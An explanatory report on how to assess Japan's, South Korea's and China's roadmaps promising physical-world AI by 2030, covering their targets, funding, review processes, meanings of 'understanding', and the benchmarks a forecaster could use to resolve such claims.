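# Judging national roadmaps that promise AI able to understand the physical world by a set date

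## What a dated AI roadmap is and what it means to understand physical reality

Noetra Corp. is a Japanese company that develops AI models with public money from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a funding agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Its core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Noetra's aim for fiscal 2030 (1 April 2030 to 31 March 2031) is "Real-world Native AI", which it describes as AI that understands physical properties and suits deployment in real environments. Its announcement is a roadmap, a published plan that assigns results to dates or phases over several years. South Korea and China have roadmaps for the same field, and a reader of any of them is left wondering how likely the result is to exist by the date.

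People act on such dates long before they arrive. METI has pledged 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the current fiscal year, out of up to 1 trillion yen over five years, according to The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*. At a launch event in July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke of 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040, and a METI official spoke of 10 million robots working in Japan by the same year, according to GENIAC (2026), METI's support programme for generative AI. The robots are meant for a shrinking labour market. Fortune (2026) reported a projection that the working-age population will fall by nearly 15 million over two decades. A warehouse operator who believes the date will plan for fewer staff. Safety officials also need lead time. METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて*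 (2026), a briefing on the government's robot strategy, lists rules, standards and safety certification among the work to be done alongside deployment.

The date alone is a poor guide for any of these people. NEDO itself, in the terms for a survey of technology trends, describes progress in physical AI as discontinuous and fast, and forecasts as extremely uncertain. An agency can hold that view and still fund work towards a fixed year, since it can hardly budget without one. But the year may then owe more to the budget than to anyone's estimate of when the technology will work, so readers need another way to estimate that.

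### The parts of a roadmap

Most roadmaps divide the work into phases, each with its own task. Noetra has three, which lead from a language model to a model for text, images, video and audio, and then to the physical aim for 2030. A milestone is narrower than a phase. It is a specific result promised for a stated date. Atom, a Japanese robot maker that also receives NEDO money, has an unusually concrete one. By September 2029 it wants 200 humanoid robots, 150,000 hours of usable training data, and a task success rate of 90% in conditions that its model has trained on and 75% in unfamiliar surroundings, according to NEDO's project summary, *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. An outsider could check those numbers, although the company will measure success on its own benchmark.

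Funding agencies also distinguish a programme's outputs, which are what it makes, from its outcomes, which are the changes its products bring about in the world. For an AI hardware project, NEDO's output targets were a fivefold gain in energy efficiency for one line of research and a tenfold gain for another, measured against equivalent technology at the start. Its outcome target was at least 400 billion yen of the world market in 2032. Engineers can reach the efficiency targets largely through their own work, but the market target also depends on customers and rivals. Outcomes can also be due long after outputs. A NEDO robot-integration programme has a final output target of at least three model installations in fiscal 2029 and an outcome target of a market of about 390 billion yen in 2040.

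A programme can therefore deliver every output on schedule and change nothing. The intended outcome might also arrive without the output, for example if Japanese factories filled with capable robots that run on foreign models. Japan has set both kinds of target for fiscal 2030. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), the ministry's scheme for evaluating the project, lists the finished model as the output. The outcome is that at least 80% of the state-supported firms that put physical AI into practice use that model. "The 2030 target" could refer to either, so anyone using the phrase needs to specify which.

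A stage gate is a scheduled review that decides whether a project continues, changes or loses its funding. Under NEDO's March 2026 basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, outside experts assess the Noetra project every year, and METI adds quarterly check-ins. The experts consider the model's performance and the progress of competitors abroad, and they may revise the targets or end the work. These reviews may alert forecasters to trouble years before the deadline, but each one also lets officials change the target. If they change it four times, the project may easily meet its target in the fifth year even though the original claim hasn't come true.

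### Forecast, target and commitment

Suppose a minister says, "By 2031 our robots will clear any kitchen table." She may be making a forecast, which is a statement of belief, so the natural reply is to ask how sure she is. If she is 60% sure and the robots fail, her estimate was not necessarily wrong. Only a long run of her forecasts would show whether her 60% can be trusted.

She may instead be naming a target, a result that people will work towards. Managers sometimes set targets earlier than they expect to meet them, because a distant date attracts less money and effort. The minister could announce 2031 and privately expect 2035 without deceiving anyone who knows how targets work.

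The sentence may also be a commitment, in which case she owes somebody the result and faces a penalty for failing, such as having to refund taxpayers or losing her post. The word "will" fits all three readings, so a reader has to check the context for a probability or a penalty for missing the date.

By this test Noetra's dates are targets. The company "aims to build" its language model and "plans to develop" the multimodal one by fiscal 2028, but for 2030 it "will pursue the realization" of Real-world Native AI. It could keep that promise by working towards such AI for five years without ever achieving it. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the winning proposal, describes an even weaker aim, with the proposers seeking to *contribute* to such AI. News coverage tends to make the claims firmer. The Next Web reported that the company "aims to ship" all three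 systems. It also put the first at fiscal 2027, a year too late, because Noetra wrote of a phased start in the year *ending* March 2027, which is fiscal 2026.

The closest thing to a commitment in Japan's roadmap is its funding, which obliges the state to pay for research regardless of what the research produces. Even that funding is committed only one year at a time, because each new budget has to pass a stage gate, and the 1 trillion yen figure is a maximum.

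A target can also depend on a forecast. *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (Seisanzai Japan, 2026) reports that the Japanese government wants 20 trillion yen of a world AI robot market predicted to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040. The government set the target itself, but METI cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the forecast. If the market grew to only 30 trillion yen, Japanese firms could win the one-third share they are after and still take only 10 trillion yen, half the target.

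### A robot picks up an unfamiliar cup

Physical AI is AI that perceives, predicts and acts on real objects and places, usually through robots, vehicles or factory machines. *Physical AI System* (2025), a proposal from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), defines the term more strictly, as AI that acquires its intelligence through direct contact with its surroundings, using sensors and motors. METI's broader definition includes self-driving cars and the automatic control of whole factories. Unlike older automation, physical AI adapts to its circumstances. A conventional industrial robot repeats the movement that somebody programmed, whereas a laundry-folding robot shown at an Osaka trade fair in December 2026 adjusts its movements to the shape and position of each garment, according to News On Japan's *Physical AI Takes Center Stage at Osaka Robot Exhibition*.

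Suppose someone in a kitchen tells such a robot to "put that cup on the shelf". The cup is tall and handmade, with a tiny handle, half full of tea, and unlike any in the robot's training data. A programmed arm would reach for the spot where its programmer expected a cup and miss this one.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Given a picture of the counter and the spoken request, it produces a series of small commands, such as moving the arm forward, turning the wrist and closing the fingers. Developers train such models on recordings of many earlier tasks, often ones in which a person steered the robot by remote control, as Atom plans to do. This cup is new to the model, but the recordings included mugs and jugs, and developers hope the model learned enough from those to handle it.

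A world model instead predicts how a scene or environment will change, including in response to actions. Before the arm moves, software can use the world model to test several grips. If the model predicts that the cup will tip and spill the tea when held by the handle but stay level when held around the body, the robot uses the second grip. Many robots have no separate world model and go straight from picture to movement, so whatever they have learned about tea is only implicit in the weights of the model that controls them.

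Cameras do not show how heavy a cup is or how slippery its glaze is. A robot can detect these properties only when it grips the cup and a force sensor registers that the cup has begun to slide. Developers have little data of this kind because the web has many pictures of cups but almost no measurements taken while holding one. At a workshop for the project's participants, METI's Toshikazu Okuya set out a plan to build datasets on friction and touch (GENIAC, 2026).

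Both kinds of model often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Noetra would supply the foundation model, and robot makers and factory owners would adapt it. So in March 2031 Noetra could deliver exactly the model it planned, even if no robot in Japan can yet lift the cup.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Whether that would count as success depends on what "understanding physical reality" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

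One sense of understanding physical reality is being able to answer questions about scenes. An examiner shows a model a photograph of a cup at the edge of a counter, asks what will happen if a cat jumps up, or which of two cups is nearer, and marks the answers against a key. These tests are cheap and quick to run, and they need no robot.

Another is predicting what happens next. The model gets the first seconds of a video, perhaps with the action that follows ("the gripper pulls left"), and has to produce the rest. The examiner then compares the prediction with what really happened. A predicted video of a cup being lifted can look realistic and still be useless for choosing a grip, if the model also shows the cup rising smoothly from grips that would drop it.

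The last is acting successfully on real objects. One test is to give a robot a hundred unfamiliar cups and count how many it puts on the shelf unbroken and in reasonable time.

A system can meet one of these three meanings of understanding without meeting another. For example, a model may correctly explain why a wet glass is hard to hold but be no help in holding one, and a warehouse arm with a suction pad can lift boxes without being able to answer questions about them. A result under one meaning is therefore at best weak evidence about another, so the forecaster has to decide which meaning is at issue.

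The Japanese texts do not settle which meaning of "understand" applies. The final target in NEDO's basic plan is a model that can *reason* over language, images, sound and information about real space, and the measures the agency has in mind so far are existing benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. That is close to answering questions. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal adds prediction: it describes recognising, reproducing and predicting the real world. Daisuke Okanohara of Noetra went furthest. At the workshop that GENIAC reported, he gave the objective as AI that can "understand the real world and take concrete action". The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略*, the outline of the national robot strategy, explicitly separates multimodal AI that understands the real world from physical AI that generates actions from that understanding and carries out tasks. In that usage, a model could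 understand the cup completely and never touch it. A forecaster who takes understanding to mean answering questions will rightly give a higher probability for 2030 than one who takes it to include action, and the two may believe they disagree about the technology when they are only using different definitions.

### From a promise to a probability

The remedy is to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. For the cup example, these would specify which cups to use, how many attempts to make, who counts the successes, what share of attempts must succeed and by what date. The Japanese plan cannot include such criteria yet, because NEDO found no established measure of performance for multimodal models and leaves the choice of measure to a yearly review.

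A reference class is the set of comparable past cases from which a forecast starts. For a government's promise of physical AI, the class might consist of earlier government AI programmes, dates that governments set for driverless cars, or dates that companies set for robots. No choice is obviously right, because a class narrow enough to resemble the case at hand may contain only four or five examples, and broadening it adds many cases that have little to do with robots.

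A base rate is the share of similar cases in which an event happened, here the share of comparable milestones met on time. If 20 such milestones fell due and 5 were met on time (invented figures), the base rate is 25%, and a forecaster would start there and adjust for good reasons. Starting from the record helps avoid the common mistake of studying one plan closely, finding it sensible and forgetting how many sensible plans ran late.

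The first step is to read Japan's plan alongside those of South Korea and China to establish what each government has promised. The second is to choose a test and write down the question before looking at the record, so that nobody can pick the test to suit the answer. The third is to derive a base rate from that record, which covers the state AI programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, government targets for driverless vehicles and robots, and the dates companies gave for driverless cars and humanoids. The fourth is to examine where Japan's plan could slip and whether its managers have the means to keep its dates, and to compare the result with technical trends, expert surveys and forecasting platforms. The last is to estimate the probability that Japan will meet its 2030 target.

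## Reading the 2030 plans of Japan, South Korea and China

In July 2026 Noetra and its four core members published a press release with a few paragraphs of plans and several quotations from chief executives. The terms of Noetra's public funding are in other documents: NEDO's basic plan and call for proposals, both from March 2026, METI's evaluation scenario from April, and NEDO's summary of the winning bid. These are a better starting point for a forecaster, because officials will use them to decide whether to continue the funding.

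The government calls the whole project FRONTia. Noetra builds and releases the models, while the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body, leads more basic research in parallel. NEDO required bids to cover all the work, and its award list has a single entry, so FRONTia has no rival team to fall back on if Noetra struggles.

### Three phases

From fiscal 2026, Noetra aims to build a reasoning model that handles Japanese well, follows instructions and can serve as the core of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By fiscal 2028, it plans an "omni-modal" model that processes text, images, video and audio together. Real-world Native AI is planned for fiscal 2030. Noetra explains it mainly as understanding "physical properties such as spatial awareness", an odd phrase because spatial awareness is an ability, not a physical property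 of objects.

In its summary of the winning bid, NEDO lists the last product as a "world foundation model" that can also recognise physical space. At a workshop in July, Noetra's Yoshihisa Ijiri named a world model that can understand and generate the physical world as the ultimate goal, according to METI (2026). So the product due in fiscal 2030 is probably a world model or something close to one, and other firms would have to turn it into software that moves a robot's arm. In the basic plan, NEDO defines "real-world native" as AI that treats the digital and the physical world as one, by combining many kinds of data and processing them consistently. This definition describes a design, and it is hard to think of a test that such a design could fail.

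The target for the first phase is clearer. METI wants the first model to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. Noetra is then to widen the range of data and deepen the reasoning in stages, for use in robots, factory control and self-driving vehicles. Matching freely available models is a modest aim for a project with this budget, but a sensible one for a company that is still hiring. Noetra planned for about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026 and meant to train them before assigning them to teams. Open models keep improving, so the performance Noetra has to match will have risen by the time its first model is assessed.

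Politicians tend to skip these steps. At the launch event, according to METI, its minister Ryosei Akazawa simply promised a model "capable of understanding the real world".

### The money and the machines

The one trillion yen is a maximum, but some press reports don't treat it as one. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a project that "commits a total of one trillion yen". A Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), correctly presents it as a maximum. The total is still open, since NEDO's call for proposals asked bidders to propose a provisional five-year figure. The first contract runs only to March 2028, so it covers at most two of the five fiscal years, and NEDO can shrink or stop the work if the government changes its budget or policy.

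Published figures differ even for the first year. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* gives the 387.3 billion yen that METI announced in June. NEDO capped any single bid for that year at 383.4 billion yen, and METI's evaluation scenario gives 387.3 billion on one slide and 378.3 billion on another without explanation. These gaps are too small to affect a forecast. Reading the figure of about US$6 billion in CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) as a yearly budget would be a larger error, because it is roughly the five-year maximum converted into dollars.

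Much of the plan depends on a computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka. It is planned to hold about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the chips that do the training calculations, and NVIDIA (2026) puts the centre's capacity at 140 megawatts. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use other providers' computers in Japan.

These dates leave little slack. The omni-modal model is due by the end of March 2029, nine or ten months after the centre opens. If the opening slipped by a year, Noetra would have to train that model entirely on other machines, and it would have less than two years to use the centre's machines before the final deadline.

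NVIDIA writes of "open" foundation models, but NEDO requires Noetra to provide the weights to Japanese developers, and the summary of the winning bid mentions release within Japan. NEDO also intends to own the intellectual property from the development track. A foreign laboratory might therefore be unable to test the 2030 model itself, or might have to ask a Japanese partner to run the tests.

### What NEDO will accept in 2029 and 2031

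NEDO has set two goals that correspond to Noetra's later phases. By March 2029 Noetra must develop a model that can recognise and reason over language, images, video and audio, and generate synthetic data, which are artificial examples that companies can use to train their own models. NEDO wants this version released early so that firms can start work while development continues. By March 2031 the model must also reason over information about real space, including physical properties, and serve as a base for companies' physical AI.

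Neither goal sets a threshold for success. Suppose someone shows the 2031 model a hundred pictures of cups being lifted and asks each time whether the tea will spill. A model that is right 95 times can reason about physical properties, but on a generous reading, so can one that is right 60 times. NEDO would have to decide for itself whether 60 was enough.

NEDO found no established measure for multimodal models, so a technical committee will review the measures and targets every year with a governing board that METI organises.

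There is a reasonable case for this, because a benchmark chosen in 2026 could be useless by 2031 if every model gets full marks or researchers have stopped using it. NEDO also says that the measures should follow major ones established worldwide, which makes it harder to choose an easy test written in Japan. But Noetra's own research programme includes work on evaluating physical AI, so the company may help to design the tests it later has to pass.

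NEDO could have kept this flexibility and still set a standard. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company that also supplies engineers to Noetra, has a separate NEDO grant for a model that helps indoor robots understand their surroundings. According to NEDO's project summaries, the goal is to match or beat the main open models of similar size at finding the object or area that a phrase refers to, so the standard rises as those models improve. A similar rule for Noetra might require the 2031 model to come within a stated margin of the best open model on the benchmarks researchers use at that time.

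Noetra may have given NEDO quantitative targets. NEDO's criteria for scoring the bids included whether a bidder had set such targets, for example benchmark scores, justified them and explained how to reach them, so a winning bid without any would be surprising. NEDO's public summary has none, however, so the most useful figures for a forecaster may be held by NEDO but unpublished.

NEDO plans an interim evaluation in fiscal 2028 and a final one in fiscal 2030, the same years the goals are due. Each goal is due on the last day of its fiscal year, so the evaluators may have to judge a model that Noetra is still training. NEDO notes that it may move the evaluations.

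The national policy behind the project also changes quickly. The Cabinet adopted its first AI basic plan in December 2025 and had a second ready by July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says the situation had "once again changed significantly" within six months, and commends the spirit of a "perpetual beta", a product that its makers never declare finished. FRONTia has at least four more years to run, so it may well outlast several plans.

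### The targets that do have numbers

METI's evaluation scenario schedules the quarterly check-ins and the stage gates. At the gates, officials and experts judge half a year's results and decide whether to approve the next year's budget request and, separately, the payment. METI intends to publish the outcomes as far as confidentiality allows. These reviews may not keep a project on schedule, but the published outcomes should at least show outsiders when a target has changed.

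One of the scenario's numerical targets also requires Noetra to release the weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. Delivery is easy to check, because Japanese developers should have the first model to download by 31 March 2027. Missing that deadline would be a bad sign for 2030. But a poor model counts as much as a good one, so meeting the target every year would not show what the models can do.

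METI also wants leading conferences to accept 30 papers from the project's joint research in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028. Reviewers at these conferences judge whether the work is new and sound, so the count is some evidence of good research. It is weak evidence about Noetra's model, since a paper on speech recognition counts too. METI expects three papers per research theme in both years, so the doubling would come from having twice as many themes. The 2026 target may be harder to meet because NEDO scheduled the contract signing for late August 2026, which left about seven months to write 30 papers and get them accepted.

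The 80% adoption target for fiscal 2030 is a weaker measure of success than it sounds, because METI defines "use" broadly. A firm counts if it builds a specialised model on top of Noetra's or develops something with synthetic data that Noetra's model generated. A robot maker could therefore train an American model on Noetra's artificial videos and still count. METI plans to gather the figure from company reports and interviews at the reviews. It could also raise the share by making use of the model a condition of state support, since the target covers only firms that receive such support.

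The scenario's climate target has even less to do with Noetra. METI hopes that AI will help to cut Japan's carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It got there by multiplying Japan's 2023 emissions by the savings that the International Energy Agency expects from AI:

- Industry: 340 million tonnes × 9.6% ≈ 33 million
- Transport: 190 million tonnes × 4.0% ≈ 8 million
- Buildings: 310 million tonnes × 6.8% ≈ 21 million

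Those savings come from AI in general. Japan could achieve all of them with foreign software, or miss them although Noetra's model worked perfectly.

METI has set no numerical target for capability itself. For fiscal 2026, it lists benchmark performance as a measure but leaves the level to the committee that selected the bid. For fiscal 2028, it leaves the level to the governing board and the stage-gate committee. Its outcome measures for fiscal 2030 include no benchmark, only the adoption rate and the amount of private investment. NEDO's experts will still test the models every year, but Japan could meet every numerical target METI has set with a model that understands very little about physical objects.

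### Robot makers with exact targets

The same agency has funded companies that promise much more specific results. Atom, the humanoid maker, aims to reach success rates of 90% in trained conditions and 75% in unfamiliar surroundings by September 2029. Its interim milestone, set for August 2027, is 30 robots, 10,000 hours of data, and success rates of 75% and 60%. Atom expects to need 15 times as much data to raise each rate by another 15 percentage points. A forecaster can use the interim milestone as an early test, because a company that reaches only 50% in 2027 is unlikely to reach 90% two years later.

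Even so, the target is incomplete. Atom plans to publish its benchmark, but NEDO's summary omits the list of tasks and the number of attempts, and a success rate means little without them. At 90%, a robot that tries 200 picks an hour will fail 20 times, or once every three minutes. That might be tolerable for soft toys but not for glassware. Atom also plans to record how often people have to intervene, how fast the robots work and how much of the time they are running, which may matter more to a warehouse owner than the success rate.

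SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, is developing two-armed robots for packing and similar factory work. In a laboratory copy of the workplace, it wants the complete system to finish at least 95% of tasks and the model alone to finish 80%. It also wants at least half the throughput of a human worker. The complete system includes software that predicts failures and stops the robot, and a remote operator who can then take over. The 95% target therefore includes some of the operator's work and overstates what the AI is expected to do alone.

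These companies have an easier job than NEDO in one respect, because they are building robots for particular tasks, while Noetra's model has to serve many firms whose needs nobody can list in advance. That explains why Noetra has no single success rate, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no threshold at all.

### South Korea's race for first place

South Korea's most prominent target is to lead the world in physical AI by 2030. Its National AI Strategy Committee announced the goal in a December 2025 action plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*. Each of the plan's 98 tasks has a deadline, so outsiders can check whether the ministries completed them on time. First place is much harder to check, because a government could claim it for exports, patents, robots per worker or the score of its best model, and in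 2030 officials will be tempted to choose whichever ranking they top. South Korea could also make all the progress it hopes for and still come third because China and the United States moved faster.

The science ministry followed with a strategy in July 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *지역 AX 1조4131억원 투자…정부, 피지컬 AI '세계 1위 도약' 시동* that it plans to spend 1.4131 trillion won by 2030 on bringing AI to regional industries. Officials also spoke of a robot in every household and an end to deaths from industrial accidents. Both goals are measurable, but 박 gives no date for either.

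The ministry's world-model project has a far better target. By the project's end, world models should raise robots' task success rate by more than 20 percentage points over the rate without them. According to Digital Today, officials put the best gain achieved anywhere so far at 14.5 points. A group of ten companies, universities and institutes led by LG Electronics has from May 2026 to December 2027 to build the models and connect them to robots. Its budget is 34 billion won, roughly 1% of what Japan has set aside for Noetra's first year. The group is developing three kinds of model in parallel: one that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions to keep the physics consistent, one that generates rare accidents for training, and a lighter one that simplifies the scene to predict quickly.

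A robot that puts 50 of 100 unfamiliar cups on the shelf without a world model will have to put more than 70 there with one. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the comparison shows what the world model adds. The result depends on what the robot does with real objects, so the test measures understanding in the sense of acting.

The target is weak because the possible gain depends on the robot's starting score. A robot that already shelves 85 cups cannot improve by 20, however good the world model is, while one that shelves 20 has plenty of room. So the researchers have a reason to choose a weak robot or difficult tasks, and two teams could report the same gain with robots of very different quality. To prevent this, the ministry would need to specify the robot, the tasks and the starting score in advance. It plans four rounds of testing over the two years, the last at real factories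 and logistics sites, and could use the early rounds to settle these details.

Meeting this target would also be only weak evidence about 2030. It would show that a Korean world model helps robots, but whether it helps them more than a Chinese or American model would depend on what those countries had achieved by then.

### China's adoption rates

China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued guidance in August 2025 on "AI Plus", a programme for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The council wants adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have entered a new stage of what it calls the intelligent economy and intelligent society.

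These precise numbers measure something rather vague. Smart devices include robots, but also phones, computers, cars and watches. Since people buy phones far more often than robots, China could pass 90% with very few robots in homes. The council also gave no formula for the rate, so it might be a share of people, firms or devices sold. The 2035 goal has no number, and almost any rich country with widespread AI could claim to have reached it.

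China has a nearer deadline, 2027, for robots, which its officials discuss under the name "embodied AI". In its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for a secure supply chain and an internationally competitive industry by that year, with China's overall strength at an advanced world level. A forecaster could check the supply chain by counting imported parts. "Advanced" is more open to dispute than South Korea's "first", because several countries can be advanced at once.

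### The targets side by side

Japan's 2030 target is a model, South Korea's is a rank and China's is an adoption rate, so asking which country is most likely to meet its target means comparing different kinds of goals. China's target might be the easiest to meet, but we would learn the least about robots from it. In the table below, only Atom and the Korean world-model project have a number for what robots can do, and in both cases the people running the project also measure the results.

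| Plan | Date | Promised result | Measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, first model | March 2027 | Reasoning model on a par with commonly used open models | One release of weights; benchmark level not published | NEDO's outside experts |
| NEDO, interim goal | March 2029 | Model that reasons over text, images, video and audio | Benchmarks under yearly review; no threshold | NEDO's outside experts |
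| NEDO, final goal | March 2031 | Model that also reasons over physical properties | Benchmarks under yearly review; no threshold | NEDO's outside experts |
| METI, adoption | Fiscal 2030 | Wide use of the Japanese model | 80% of state-supported physical-AI firms | METI and NEDO, from company reports |
| Atom humanoid | September 2029 | Robots for factories and logistics | 90% success in trained conditions, 75% in unfamiliar surroundings | Atom, on its own benchmark |
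| South Korea, action plan | 2030 | World leader in physical AI | None stated | None named |
| South Korea, world models | December 2027 | World models that help real robots | Gain of more than 20 percentage points in task success | The ministry and project members |
| China, AI Plus | 2027 and 2030 | Widespread smart devices and AI agents | Adoption above 70%, then above 90% | None named |
| China, humanoid guidance | 2027 | Secure supply chain and competitive industry | None stated | None named |

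## Choosing a test and writing the target as a question

NEDO has published no threshold for Noetra's 2031 model, so forecasters have to supply their own. The tests that researchers already use are a natural source, since they come with scores for today's models and often for people. All of these tests can give misleading results, and the wording of a question about 2030 has to allow for that.

### Questions about rooms and objects

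VSI-Bench, introduced in *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can keep track of a room. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices and factories. A model might have to count the cabinets, estimate the height of a stool or plan a route. Estimates earn partial credit, so a guess of 56 cm for a 50 cm stool scores 0.8 out of 1.

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They were almost perfect on layout and lost most of their marks on sizes and distances. A model that estimated sizes and distances more accurately than people could therefore beat the human average and still do poorly on layout.

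NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports scores on this test of 60.9 for Cosmos 3 Super, the company's most capable open world model, and 63.0 for RynnBrain 8B, a small model for robots. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average on general tests but scored only 47.5 on this one.

That is an odd order, and practice on similar questions may explain part of it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a small model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, then tested it on VSI-Bench without the videos. Its score rose from 25.9 to 44.7, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the videos. The model had learned patterns in the answers, such as "two" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. The team, which included some of VSI-Bench's makers, then removed the most guessable questions, over half the total. On the remaining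 set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, the score without the videos was 32.0.

*PhysBench* is closer to NEDO's wording, which requires the 2031 model to reason about physical properties. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has 10,002 multiple-choice questions on topics such as mass, friction, light, collisions and fluids. People got 95.9% right and GPT-4o, the best model at release, got 49.5%, while guessing would give 25%. The team also prepared nearly 90,000 further items for research, which developers could train on to raise a model's score.

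Two tests from November 2026 show how much results depend on the model tested. In *CaveBench* (2026), a model works backwards from observations of a simulated apparatus to the events that caused them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.0%, but GPT-6 Luna scored 28.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 16.5%. Anyone who tried only the last two would have thought the problems were beyond current models. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), the best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers. Neither test is close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

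### Predicting what happens next

IntPhys 2 borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. In one of its computer-made scenes, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so a video in which it rolls straight through is impossible. Without the brick, the same motion is possible. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, so a model can't succeed by tracking only the ball.

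Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, found that people judged 96.4% of the main videos correctly. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, got 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the older IntPhys test, which made the problem look solved, but it scored only about 54% on IntPhys 2. The new test also has a held-out set, whose answers its makers keep secret so that nobody can train on them. People scored 92.4% on that set and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%.

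Progress since then has been slight for this family of models. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal representations and reached 57.9%. They also examined the usual measure of a model's "surprise", which compares its prediction with the video and treats a large error as a sign that something impossible happened. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, the error was larger when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, which is correct over the gap but backwards on the platform, where the ball should stop. A single fixed cut-off for the error marked about 69% of the physically possible clips as impossible.

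Prediction scores can also be high because most scenes barely change from one second to the next. According to *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a newer model, V-JEPA 2.1, picked the true continuation out of 11 candidates 73.6% of the time. The part of the model that makes predictions contributed only 29 of those percentage points. Most of the rest came from matching the future to the present, which a model can do without representing what causes motion.

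Physics-IQ avoids some of this by filming real experiments with unusual outcomes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A video model gets the first three seconds, or just one frame, and has to generate the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 means the two are as similar as two real takes of the same experiment, which never match exactly. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. The best model scored 29.5, and the models with the most realistic videos didn't have the best physics.

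By June 2026, Cosmos 3 Super had scored 59.7 on Physics-IQ when given the opening video and 43.8 when given a single frame. Letting it try several times and having another model choose the best attempt raised these scores to 63.4 and 48.9. NVIDIA also had people check videos against lists of yes-or-no questions about the objects, the motion and the physics. Videos that Cosmos 3 Super made from a single image scored 89.6, and real footage scored 94.4. The model comes close to real footage on this check but gets less than halfway there on Physics-IQ from a single image, because a video can look plausible to a viewer and still show the wrong dominoes falling.

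Flaws in Physics-IQ itself caused some of the shortfall. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked its 198 test videos and found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 and stray movements that affected the scoring in 59. After they corrected these and adapted the prompts to each model, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models and P-Video from fourth to last. They also found that Sora 2 did markedly worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A company can change its closed model without renaming it, which is a good reason to use open-weights models as the standard of comparison.

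An AI judge would make such tests cheaper, but its errors can be large. In one example from *PhyGround* (2026), people gave a generated video of a fall 1 out of 5 for gravity, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 5. For a collision between two steel balls, people gave 4.7 and Gemini gave 1.

Developers don't always publish scores with a new model. CGTN (2026) reported that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had unveiled Physis-v0.1, which the academy called "the world's first general world foundation model", but the report gave no test results. NVIDIA introduced Cosmos 3.5 in October 2026, and *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes the tools and customers around it but gives no scores.

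### Household chores and real robots

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in which software controls a robot in simulated homes. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, from cooking a brisket to tidying a bathroom. On the organisers' private test, the second-place team fully completed 41.2% of its attempts, the third 39.6% and the fourth 32.0%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

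The contest tests how models handle slightly unfamiliar situations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the ninth-placed team's paper, reports that a tray of bacon stood at the same height in the fridge in all 199 training demonstrations of one task. In seven of ten public test runs, it was on a shelf about 41 cm lower, a difference a person would hardly notice. The team mainly used π0.5, a model from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, and trained it further for the contest. The resulting model averaged 0.392 on a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, scoring at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight.

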